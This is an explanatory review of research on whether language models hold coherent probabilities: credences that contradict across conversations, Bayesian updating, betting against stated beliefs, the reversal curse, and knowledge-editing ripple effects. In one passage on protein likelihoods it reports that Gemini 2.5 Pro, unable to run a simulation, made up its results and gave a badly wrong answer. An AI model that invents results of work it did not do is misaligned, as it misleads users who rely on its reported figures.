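When the researchers put all 14 questions into a single query, the incoherence almost disappeared, and what remained was about as large as rounding would produce. Asking about an event together with its opposite also reduced the incoherence, while pairing events with little logical connection increased it. GPT-OSS-120B can therefore produce a coherent forecast from the 60 returns, but it does not produce the same forecast in each separate session.

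### One conversation or many

The same contrast appears on questions about politics, war and business. In October 2026, Filbry and colleagues tested three models on three rules of probability, with ten scenarios for each rule. They based the questions on ForecastBench, a collection used to test forecasters. These are some of the credences that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in separate conversations:

| Rule | First event | Credence | Second event | Credence |
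|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites add up to 1 | A Democrat wins the US presidency in 2028 | 0.50 | Someone else wins | 0.55 |
| Opposites add up to 1 | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026 | 0.35 | China does not | 0.88 |
| The wider event is at least as probable | Russia holds at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026 | 0.60 | Russia holds at least 75% | 0.80 |
| The same event gets the same credence | An India–Pakistan conflict kills at least 1,000 people before 2027 | 0.03 | Its death toll reaches four figures | 0.10 |

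For almost every combination of model and rule, the model broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios when the questions were asked in separate conversations. When the questions followed each other in one dialogue, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10 per cent of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. The older Qwen 2.5 32B, which does not reason before answering, also improved markedly.

The figures for separate conversations probably overstate the problem a little. Filbry and colleagues counted every violation, however small, and sampled the answers with some randomness. A model whose answers vary between 0.50 and 0.55 will often miss a total of exactly 1 by chance. One pair of questions is also about two different events, because a court can block restrictions on postal voting without striking them down. Qwen's credences of 0.70 for blocking and 0.60 for striking down were therefore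 coherent. But chance is unlikely to explain a total of 1.23 on Taiwan.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the elementary rules of probability but lack a persistent representation to apply them to across conversations. The results for single dialogues clearly support the first part. However, when a model's earlier answer is in the dialogue, the model only has to subtract it from 1 to get a consistent second answer. Gemini might answer 0.50 and 0.50 when the question about the Democrat comes first, and 0.55 and 0.45 when the other question does. Each dialogue would be coherent, but the two would contradict each other. A good score within one dialogue is therefore evidence only of local consistency.

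Asking related questions together does not make every system's answers more consistent. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 160 cases in which exactly one of three labels applies, such as whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Jev's probabilities that a label applies and that it does not apply should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times as much as variation between repeats would produce. Sending all ten questions about a case in a single request left the average at 0.064. Jev's developer has not published how the model works, but a shared request would make no difference if Jev answers each question without regard to the others.

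Jev's credences in single labels were slightly too high. When Li and colleagues asked about the three labels separately, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. They always added up to 1 when Jev was asked to choose among the labels in a single question.

The result also depends on how researchers measure the credences. For Qwen3.8-27B, the probabilities of a statement and its negation differed from a total of 1 by 0.293 on average when measured from next-token probabilities, but by 0.122 when the model stated them in words. The errors also went in opposite directions. By its next-token probabilities, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs and accepted both in 4. By its stated probabilities, it rejected both in 10 pairs and accepted both in 47. Much of the 0.293 must therefore come from the method of measurement.

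### Updating on new evidence

Coherent credences also have to change in the right way when evidence arrives. Bayes' rule gives the new credence that a patient is ill after a positive test:

p(ill, given the test) = p(test, given ill) × p(ill) / [p(test, given ill) × p(ill) + p(test, given healthy) × p(healthy)]

The prior is the credence before the evidence, the posterior is the credence after it, and the likelihoods are the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis. If a model has a prior of 0.3 that a patient is ill, and considers a positive test 60 per cent likely in the ill and 20 per cent likely in the healthy, its posterior after a positive test should be 0.18/(0.18 + 0.14), or about 0.56. If it answers 0.8, its probabilities are inconsistent, whether or not the patient is ill.

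Pal and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with the records of 767 patients, some of whom had diabetes. They showed a model a random selection of a patient's measurements and recorded its prior, then revealed the rest in a second message and recorded its posterior. They also obtained the model's likelihoods and calculated the posterior that Bayes' rule required. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which are now well behind the best systems.

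The average squared difference between the two posteriors was 0.06 for Llama and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. The square roots give typical gaps of about 24 percentage points for Llama and 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst model. Pal and colleagues also give "up to 30 per cent" as the average difference, which can be consistent with the 50-point gap because squaring gives more weight to large differences. For every model except GPT-4o, the posterior predicted the diagnosis less accurately than the prior, so the additional measurements made the forecasts worse.

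Two features of the test may have made the models look less coherent than they were. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, and the researchers took the credence from the next-token probabilities, which exaggerated the incoherence of Qwen3.8-27B. It is also hard to give a likelihood for a whole set of blood and body measurements, so some of the gap may come from poor likelihoods rather than the update itself.

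Later models update probabilities far more accurately when they can reason first. Filbry and colleagues invented proteins with a known distribution of values for each trait, then asked models which protein a measurement came from. In one case with four proteins that were equally likely before the measurement, Bayes' rule gave one a probability of 0.967 and another 0.033. Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 and 0.357 when it had to reply at once. When it could reason first, it calculated the likelihoods one by one and got both numbers right to three decimal places.

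In a harder version, the likelihoods had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly proposed a simulation but could not run one, so it made up the results and gave 0.85 to a protein whose correct probability was 0.26. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and answered 0.27.

These tasks supplied the priors and likelihoods, so they show that a model can apply Bayes' rule to numbers in its context. Filbry and colleagues also had models guess animals in a game of Twenty Questions, and compared each model's updates with its own estimates of how well each animal would fit each answer. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Without reasoning, all five models tested soon drifted from the updates their own estimates implied.

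Other recent tests give a mixed picture:

- Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models broadly followed Bayes' rule as they saw more flips of a biased coin. The errors came mainly from bad priors.
- *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared two models with human participants. Both models mostly stated lower posteriors than their own priors and likelihoods implied, while the human errors were more spread out.
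- Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven models and found that those that were better at accumulating evidence about a hidden quantity did not reliably use it in their final prediction.
- *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced a Bayesian coherence coefficient to compare models of different sizes.

Following Bayes' rule more closely does not always improve a model's answers. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (May 2026), Chen, Jörke and colleagues compared several ways for a model to take in evidence and measured how far each departed from a Bayesian update. Some came close, while others seemed to rely on learned rules of thumb, which often did better on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in places.

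For example, suppose two tests almost always agree, but a model's likelihoods treat them as independent. If each positive result is four times as likely in the ill as in the healthy, two positive results raise the model's probability of illness from 0.5 to 0.94. The correct probability is close to 0.8, because the second test adds almost no information. A model that ignored the second test would be more accurate, even though it would contradict its own likelihoods. In the diabetes test, by contrast, the calculated posteriors predicted the diagnosis better than the stated ones for six of the seven models. Whether coherent updating helps depends on how accurate the model's other beliefs are.

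### Betting against stated beliefs

A Dutch book assumes that a believer will bet at the prices its credences imply. As described earlier, the models that Pal and colleagues tested often did not bet this way. Their betting test used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. Each model first gave its credence, then received an imaginary $100, the market's probability and instructions to bet to maximise a given payoff.

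For one of the two payoff rules, the best bet follows from a formula known as the Kelly criterion. If the model's credence p is higher than the market's probability m, it should bet on "yes" as follows:

bet = capital × (p − m) / (1 − m)

One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The market's probability was 0.454. A model with a credence of 0.554 should bet $100 × 0.1/0.546, or about $18, on "yes". For most models, the actual bets were further from the amounts this rule gives for their credences than bets of $0 would have been.

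The stronger models, GPT-4o and both Gemini models, placed the best possible bet every time when the question was whether a fair coin would land heads and the market's probability was 0.25 or 0.75. Gemma 2 9B sometimes chose the wrong side even in this simple case, so its results on Metaculus may only reflect a lack of skill at betting.

The betting prompt required the models to estimate the probability themselves before comparing their estimate with the market's. A model may therefore have formed a new credence at that point, perhaps influenced by the market's figure, and bet sensibly on it. It would then have held different credences in the same event in two contexts, which is the kind of conflict GPT-OSS-120B showed across separate sessions. The experiment cannot distinguish such a model from one that ignores its credence when it acts.

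Later models did better at matching their decisions to their credences in the medical tests by Yamin and colleagues, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also checked whether each model's credences were consistent with each other. A model's credence that a patient is ill should equal the average of the credences it would have if it learned, say, the patient's age group, weighted by how probable it considers each group. If it considers two groups equally probable and would give 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other, its credence without that information should be 0.3. The models typically missed this average by much more than a simple statistical program trained on the patient data did. No model was best throughout, and models whose decisions matched their stated credences well did not necessarily have consistent credences.

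## The reversal curse: facts stored in one direction

A model's credences can also be inconsistent when people ask about the same fact in both directions. In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is probably an example of the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer the question that goes from B to A.

### Experiments with invented celebrities

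*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave the effect its name and tested it with facts about invented people, because with real facts it is hard to tell whether a model worked out the reverse of a sentence or read it somewhere. GPT-4 wrote names and descriptions, which the researchers paired at random to produce sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first in one group of 30 facts, and the description always came first in another. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. The training data also included facts about other people in both orders, to give the models a chance to learn that such statements hold both ways.

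The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences, then tested it on new questions. When the training sentences put the description first, the largest version, GPT-3-175B, supplied the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1 per cent of the time. When they put the name first, it scored 50.0 per cent in the trained direction and zero in the other. The 50.0 per cent is lower than the 96.7 per cent partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

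A model might have learned something about the reverse of a fact without learning enough to answer correctly. To check, Berglund and colleagues used facts that the model had been trained on with the name first. They gave the model the description and compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same data. They found no detectable difference. The result was the same with other model sizes, a model from the Llama family and a larger dataset.

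The failure disappears when the prompt contains "A is B", and GPT-4 then easily concludes that B is A. The model can therefore make the inference, but training on "A is B" does not teach it that B is A.

The researchers asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it was right 79 per cent of the time. They then asked it to name the child of each parent in the resulting 1,573 child–parent pairs. GPT-4 named the child in 33 per cent of cases, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, and fine-tuning may have taught GPT-4 to avoid questions about private individuals. However, Llama models without that fine-tuning were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

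### Why training strengthens one direction

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne composed Abyssal Melodies". When the model predicts the title, it has already read the name, so training makes this title more probable after this name. But it predicts the name before it has read the title, so the sentence never trains it to produce the name from the title.

The reverse could still improve if both directions depended on the same weights. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, explain why this need not happen. In the simplest case they consider, the model is a table in which the weight w(A,B) is the score for token B coming directly after token A. The scores in A's row determine the probabilities of what follows A:

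p(B after A) = e^w(A,B) / Σᵥ e^w(A,v)

With four tokens and all weights at zero, every token follows every other with probability 0.25. Training on "A B" raises w(A,B) and lowers the other weights in A's row. If w(A,B) reaches 5 and the others stay near zero, the probability of B after A is about 0.98. The probability of A after B depends on B's row, which has not changed, so it is still 0.25.

Real models represent tokens as lists of numbers that overlap a little, so training on one pair can slightly affect others. Zhu and colleagues proved that in a slightly more realistic model, if the lists are long enough, this effect is too weak to teach the model the reverse direction. The error in the trained direction can become as small as desired while the error in the reverse direction stays large. This holds even if the model sees every other pair in both orders, which is consistent with Berglund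 and colleagues' finding that two-way examples didn't help. The same analysis applies to chains of facts. A model trained separately on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" struggles to get from A to C without writing out the step in between.

Automatically strengthening both directions would not be a good solution because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, a model that reads "John is tall" could then learn to write "tall is John".

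In terms of probability, the two directions are two ways of calculating the same thing:

p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A) = p(B) × p(A given B)

*The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes the reversal curse as a failure to make P(A)P(B|A) and P(B)P(A|B) agree. Left-to-right training on sentences with A first teaches the model only the first product. Suppose a model considers 1,000 composers equally probable. It gives Abyssal Melodies a probability of 0.99 if the composer is Hawthorne and 0.00001 if the composer is anyone else. By Bayes' rule, its probability that Hawthorne wrote Abyssal Melodies should be 0.00099/(0.00099 + 0.00001), or 0.99. A model with the reversal curse treats Hawthorne like any other composer and gives him 0.001. These probabilities cannot all belong to one distribution, so the model is inconsistent in a way that someone who forgets a name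 is not.

### Word order or the meaning of relations

Models might also fail at reversal because they have not learned that "father" and "son" describe the same relationship from opposite sides. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated this explanation from word order. They trained small models from scratch on invented families, leaving out the reverse of some facts. If the text contains only "Adam is the father of Ben", three questions test different things:

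- "Adam is the father of whom?" keeps both the relation and the order of the text.
- "Who is the son of Adam?" requires the opposite relation, but still runs from Adam to Ben.
- "Who is the father of Ben?" keeps the relation, but runs from Ben to Adam.

With suitable training, the models correctly answered over 95 per cent of the questions about the opposite relation when the order matched the training text, so they had learned how "father" and "son" are connected. They did far worse when the order was reversed. The drop was about as large for symmetric relations such as friendship, where there is no second word to learn. When the training text gave people's jobs in both orders, the gap almost disappeared. Word order therefore caused the gap in these models. However, the sentences came from a few templates, and the researchers did not measure the gap in a model trained on ordinary text.

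Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that the curse arises because transformers, the type of network behind most language models, represent the same concept inconsistently and mix it up with others. A model they designed to predict internal representations overcame the curse without reversed training data. This is compatible with the importance of word order, since a model that represented Ben the same way wherever he appeared might need less training in each direction.

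### Storing a fact and recalling it

A model that answers a reverse question wrongly may still have stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether models had stored a fact and whether they could recall it. The study used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which newer models have since overtaken.

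To test storage, they showed a model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appeared, and had it finish the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if the model gave the right answer more than half the time without written reasoning. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage. The answer to a direct question is whatever the passage mentions second, and the answer to a reverse question is whatever it mentions first. For example, if a passage mentions that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" is the direct question and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" is the reverse.

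GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third. A fact counted as recalled only if the model answered two direct and two reverse questions about it correctly. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it had stored when asked directly and 74 per cent when asked in reverse. The wording of the questions did not significantly affect the overall results. However, some answers can become right while others become wrong, leaving the total unchanged, as Faghih and colleagues found with paraphrases.

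Two further results suggest that the models had trouble getting at the facts, not that the facts were missing:

- In multiple-choice questions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both.
- Written reasoning raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2.

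Neither a list of options nor time to reason reveals which band played at the Boardwalk, so the information must come from the model's weights. Reasoning could also help a model guess, but it helped much more with stored facts. In models designed to reason, it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts they had failed to recall, but at most 20 per cent of the facts they had not stored. Reasoning also made correct answers more consistent across repeated attempts, which more varied guessing would not do.

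Obscure facts show the same difference between storage and recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3 per cent of the obscure facts it had stored and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones.

### How the options help

Multiple-choice questions about a reversed fact may be easier because they let the model use the direction it has learned. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six models on the invented celebrities. When a fact had appeared with the name first, the models could produce the name from the description less than 4 per cent of the time, but they picked the right name from four options 65 to 78 per cent of the time.

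For facts that had appeared with the description first, the models gave the right name 85 to 94 per cent of the time without options. When they chose from four options that included the right name, they scored only 22 to 31 per cent, about as well as random guessing.

Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. The models mostly started from a name, even when the question gave a description. This works if the model has learned to get from the name to the description, because it can check whether the description fits each name. If it has learned only to get from the description to the name, starting from a name doesn't help. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed Abyssal Melodies, but when given four names to choose from, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him.

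A model that recognises Oasis in a list may therefore be recalling the fact in its original direction. Written reasoning could work similarly, by letting the model name some Manchester bands and check where each first played. Calderon and colleagues did not test this separately, but they conclude more generally that reasoning helps a model find what it has stored.

### One stored fact or two

A model that learns to answer in both directions may still store the fact in a form that has a direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined two models that had learned to answer in both directions by filling in missing words: BERT-Large, which can use the words on both sides of a gap, and Gemma 3 4B, which reads from left to right. For Gemma, they placed a copy of each sentence, with some words hidden, before the full sentence, so that the model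 had to work out the hidden words when predicting the full version.

On held-out facts about invented celebrities, BERT correctly answered 86.4 per cent of the reverse questions and Gemma 45.0 per cent. Ordinary next-word training left accuracy near zero. When the researchers stopped hiding the part of each sentence that the reverse question asked for, both models' accuracy fell to zero. The models had to be trained to produce that part, and learning the rest of the sentence was not enough.

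Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared each model's internal activations just before it answered a question and its reverse. If the model used a single record for both, these activations should have been more alike than those for unrelated facts, but they were far apart. A probe also failed to find a consistent change that turned a fact into its reverse. In Gemma, it could not distinguish fact-reverse pairs from pairs of unrelated facts by the difference between their activations. The researchers conclude that the models seem to store the two directions separately.

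The evidence is indirect. Just before answering, a model is preparing a different name for each direction, so the numbers would differ somewhat even if both answers came from one record. Coda-Forno and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe could detect only simple, linear patterns.

These results conflict with one of Calderon and colleagues' conclusions, but not with their measurements. Their storage test shows only that a model can get from the earlier part of a passage to the later part. A model with a single entry in that direction would pass the test, answer the direct question, and recognise the right option in a reverse multiple-choice question. It would struggle to answer the reverse question straight away, but might find the answer by reasoning through candidates. Calderon and colleagues observed this pattern, so separate entries can explain their results.

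However, they also conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one. Multiple choice cannot establish that, because the options allow a model to use the forward entry. GPT-5's correct answers to 74 per cent of reverse questions don't establish it either, since the model may have read many of those facts in both orders. The fact is in the weights, but the model may have no direct way to retrieve it in reverse. If a fact has a separate entry for each direction, the two can also disagree, for instance if someone edits only one.

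### Training on reversed text

The simplest remedy is to add a backward copy of each training text, as Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. The model still predicts the next word, but in the backward copy that word is one that came earlier in the original.

Reversing the order of all the words does not work well, because it also reverses names. "Cruise was born to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Pfeiffer Lee Mary to born was Cruise", so the model learns to produce, or start from, a backward name. In a test with made-up names, this method achieved 95.8 per cent accuracy on two-word names but only 2.0 per cent on five-word names. Keeping each name intact raised accuracy to 100 per cent for both. Another version cuts the text into random segments and reverses their order, but keeps the word order within each segment.

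Golovneva and colleagues tested these methods on a seven-billion-parameter model, using text about invented celebrities. The table gives the model's accuracy, in per cent, on questions that reversed the order of the original text.

| Fine-tuning text | Name from description | Description from name |
|---|---|---|
| Original order only | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Original and reversed, with names intact | 89.7 | 6.0 |
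| Original and reversed in random segments | 99.0 | 70.0 |

Keeping names intact helped little with descriptions, because the words within each description were still reversed. The random segments were often long enough to keep a whole description in its original order.

The gains were much smaller when the researchers used reversed text in pre-training a smaller model. At best, given a parent's name, the model could name the celebrity within ten attempts 10.4 per cent of the time, compared with 3.9 per cent after ordinary training with the same computation. Training with random segments lowered the average score on standard benchmarks only slightly, from 49.4 to 48.8 per cent, even though the model saw half as much distinct text.

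Reversed training text also has to be marked as reversed, because "Alice likes Bob" does not imply that Bob likes Alice. In one of Kitouni and colleagues' tests, a model trained on unmarked reversed text wrongly treated relations as mutual in 44 per cent of cases. Adding markers around the reversed text eliminated these errors.

### Learning to fill in any gap

Bidirectional training hides parts of a text and has the model predict them from the words on either side. A sentence that puts a name before a description can then also teach the model to produce the name from the description. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) had already attributed the curse partly to the training objective, the kind of prediction a model learns to make.

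The share of text hidden during training affects whether a model can recall facts in both directions. BERT's training hides a fixed share, such as 15 per cent, so a long name is rarely hidden completely and the model can work out the hidden part from the visible part. Kitouni and colleagues tested how well models recalled pairs of made-up names. With a fixed share, the model scored 21 per cent in one direction and 22 per cent in the other. When the share varied at random between nothing and everything, the model scored 100 per cent in both.

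This kind of training is harder because the model has to learn many more kinds of prediction. On facts from Wikipedia, it raised reverse-question accuracy from 4.3 to 7.9 per cent but lowered forward-question accuracy from 14 to 11 per cent.

Masked diffusion models use the same idea to write text. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. The reversal curse affects them less, but training with random gaps does not by itself explain why. Training on "A is B" with A hidden teaches a model to fill the gap in "___ is B", but the reverse question is "B is ___", where the gap is on the other side of B.

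Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain how learning carries over from one position to the other in a model with a single layer. The amount that B adds to the score for putting A in the gap is:

contribution = attention from the gap to B × stored evidence for A given B

How much attention B receives depends on its position, but the stored evidence does not. Training on "___ is B" strengthens this evidence, and the model can also use it to complete "B is ___", provided that it still attends enough to B when filling the gap.

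To test this, the researchers trained small models on pairs of symbols that always appeared in the same order. When they reversed the order in sequences of ten symbols, the diffusion model recovered the right symbol 43.1 per cent of the time, while a left-to-right model never did. As the theory predicts, the result depended on how the model encoded position. Reverse accuracy rose to 99.8 per cent with a method that affects only attention and makes it follow a fixed rule for distance, and fell to 11.5 per cent with one that mixes position into the stored evidence.

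The theory is compatible with separate entries for the two directions, since the evidence for A given B and the evidence for B given A are still two different numbers, and hiding each name in turn trains both. In practice, when Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, on facts stated in one direction, the probability of the right reverse answer rose but stayed below that of the forward answer. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes between a model being able to represent a reverse fact and retrieving it when asked the reverse question.

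### Adding sentences that contain no new facts

Left-to-right models can sometimes learn to reverse a fact without seeing it reversed. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on 100 invented couples. For each couple, they included three kinds of statement, written as questions and answers:

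- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

Only the forward facts specify who is married to whom. Yet when asked for Bob's wife, the model named Alice in about half the cases, compared with almost none after training on the forward facts alone. The name of "Alice's husband" and the name of "Bob" are both Bob. Ma and colleagues show that in a one-layer model, training favours simple weights that treat the two phrases alike, so what the model learns about the wife of "Alice's husband" carries over to Bob.

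This training includes questions whose answer is Alice, but none of them mention Bob. The model therefore does not need to be trained on the exact reverse question, but it must still be trained to produce the name that answers it.

The method is sensitive to details. It failed when the second statement was "The name of Alice is Alice", though that is just as true. Accuracy was nearly 100 per cent when the names were single-token numbers but only about 10 per cent for names of three tokens. The model also sometimes learned to copy the name in the question, and answered that Bob's wife was Bob.

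## Knowledge editing: when a changed fact does not reach its consequences

Some facts change after a model is trained, and others were wrong in the training text. Retraining a model to correct them is expensive, so researchers have developed knowledge editing, which alters a single stored fact through a targeted change to the weights. But changing one fact usually means others must change too. If a footballer joins a club abroad, his league changes, and his country of residence probably does too. Researchers call these changes ripple effects. When an edit does not produce them, the model combines the new fact with old beliefs that contradict it.

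### How an edit works

Editing methods treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) gives the example of "Chrome", "was developed by" and "Google", where the edit replaces Google with Apple.

The most common methods begin by locating the fact in the network. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) does this by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, so that the model loses the right answer. Park and Jo then restored the original numbers in one part of the network at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. Restoring early to middle layers at the subject's last token ("rome" in "Chrome") had the strongest effect. The layers with the strongest effect are not always the best ones to edit, so Park and Jo chose their layers by testing edits.

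Each of these layers contains a grid of weights, W, that turns one list of numbers into another. Editing methods treat it as a memory. The input list k, called the key, represents the subject. The output list v, called the value, represents the relation and the object:

W × k = v

The method adjusts v in small steps until the model completes "Chrome was developed by" with "Apple". With v* as the adjusted value, it then calculates a change to the weights, Δ, so that the old key produces the new value:

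(W + Δ) × k = v*

This also affects other keys. With the smallest Δ that works, the output for another key k′ changes by

(v* − v) × (k · k′) / (k · k)

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If k is (1, 0), a key of (0.6, 0.8) receives 60 per cent of the change and a key of (0, 1) receives none. In this simple case, an edit spreads to subjects with similar keys, whether or not their facts are logically connected.

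MEMIT, a method from 2023, makes many edits at once and spreads the change over several layers, such as the fifth to the ninth in one LLaMA 3 model. AlphaEdit, from 2025, builds on MEMIT. To protect existing knowledge, it collects keys for a large sample of facts and allows only changes that have almost no effect on the outputs for those keys. Both methods are designed to produce the new object and leave everything else unchanged, and they use no information about what follows from the new fact.

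### One edit and its consequences

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests facts up to two steps away from the edited one. One example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows what each test would check after this edit, along with the scores that Park and colleagues obtained on 100 edits about popular subjects. A score of 1 means every answer was right. SUIT is Park and colleagues' own method, designed to confine the change to features specific to the subject and the new object.

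| Test | Example | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Composition I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
| Composition II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Aliases | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
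| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Nicholas Carminowe? | 0.074 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Other relations | Who is Prince's mother? | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |

Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so a question about its founder has the same answer as one about Prince Roger Nelson. AlphaEdit passed every test that referred to the subject by an alias but none that used a description of this kind. It also got 40 per cent of the answers about other relations wrong, so its edits damaged facts that should have stayed the same. The perfect preservation scores are less impressive than they look, because a model can pass by naming just one of the siblings Prince had before the edit.

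RippleEdits scores also leave out failed edits. Cohen and colleagues included an edit only if the model gave the new object when asked directly, and a test question only if the model could supply the relevant fact before the edit. This filtering separates how far an edit spreads from whether it succeeded at all, but it makes editing look more reliable than it is. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) reports that, in a test of 120 popular edits, MEMIT made GPT-2 XL state the new fact 55 per cent of the time. If a fifth of the consequences followed from successful edits and none from failed ones, 11 per cent would follow across all attempted edits.

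In 2023, Cohen and colleagues tested MEMIT, its predecessor ROME and a third method on models with up to 20 billion parameters. Average scores were between 38 and 66 per cent, and ROME did better on larger models. Edits were less likely to reach their consequences when the subject was famous, because famous subjects are connected to more facts. On GPT-J, ROME passed 53.8 per cent of the logical tests for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5 per cent for popular ones. When an edit by ROME failed a test, the model gave its old answer in only about a quarter of cases. In the rest, it declined to answer or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer, so the edit had often removed the old belief without replacing it with the right one.

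Newer results show little progress on composition. Cao and colleagues found that ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning scored between 0.00 and 0.04 on questions like the one about the founder of Paisley Park Records. However, they tested only GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 7B, which are far weaker than current models.

Damage to other facts also accumulates over repeated edits. Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits to a LLaMA 3 model, one after another. With AlphaEdit, the model still gave the new object for 96.5 per cent of the edited facts, but it retained only 16.5 per cent of the neighbouring facts it had known, compared with 71.9 per cent with SUIT.

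### Why an edit reaches some facts but not others

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, propose that an edit reaches another fact if training on the two would change the weights in similar directions. For each fact, they calculate a gradient, a list with one number per weight. Each number shows how much the probability of the answer would rise if that weight increased slightly. They then compare the gradients of two facts, x and y:

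similarity(x, y) = cos(∇P(answer to x), ∇P(answer to y))

Here ∇P is the gradient and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In a model with only two weights, gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A small training step that raises the first answer's probability would raise the second's almost as much. With gradients of (3, 4) and (4, −3), the similarity is zero, and the same step would leave the second answer's probability almost unchanged.

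Qin and colleagues edited facts in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 7B using ROME and MEMIT. The similarity between the gradients of an edited fact and those of its consequences correlated with how well the edit reached the consequences, at up to 0.85. They found no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same. The results formed two clusters, which they attribute to successful and failed edits, so part of the correlation may come from the difference between these groups. They stress that they have not shown that similar gradients cause ripple effects.

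Three kinds of failure fit the explanation. In each example, an edit has made the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria:

- The models complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". A sentence and its negation have very similar gradients, so the edit makes "Syria" more probable after both.
- When asked what language DiCaprio speaks, the models tend to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". For this question, the gradient for "Syria" is closer to that of the edited fact than the gradient for "Arabic" is.
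- An edit in English often has no effect on the same question in Chinese, or the reverse. The gradients for the two languages have a similarity near zero.

Qin and colleagues summarise all three as cases of low gradient similarity, but the model fails on negation because the similarity is high. An edit can spread to a sentence that contradicts it if their gradients are similar. Similarity therefore predicts which sentences an edit will affect, whether or not it should affect them.

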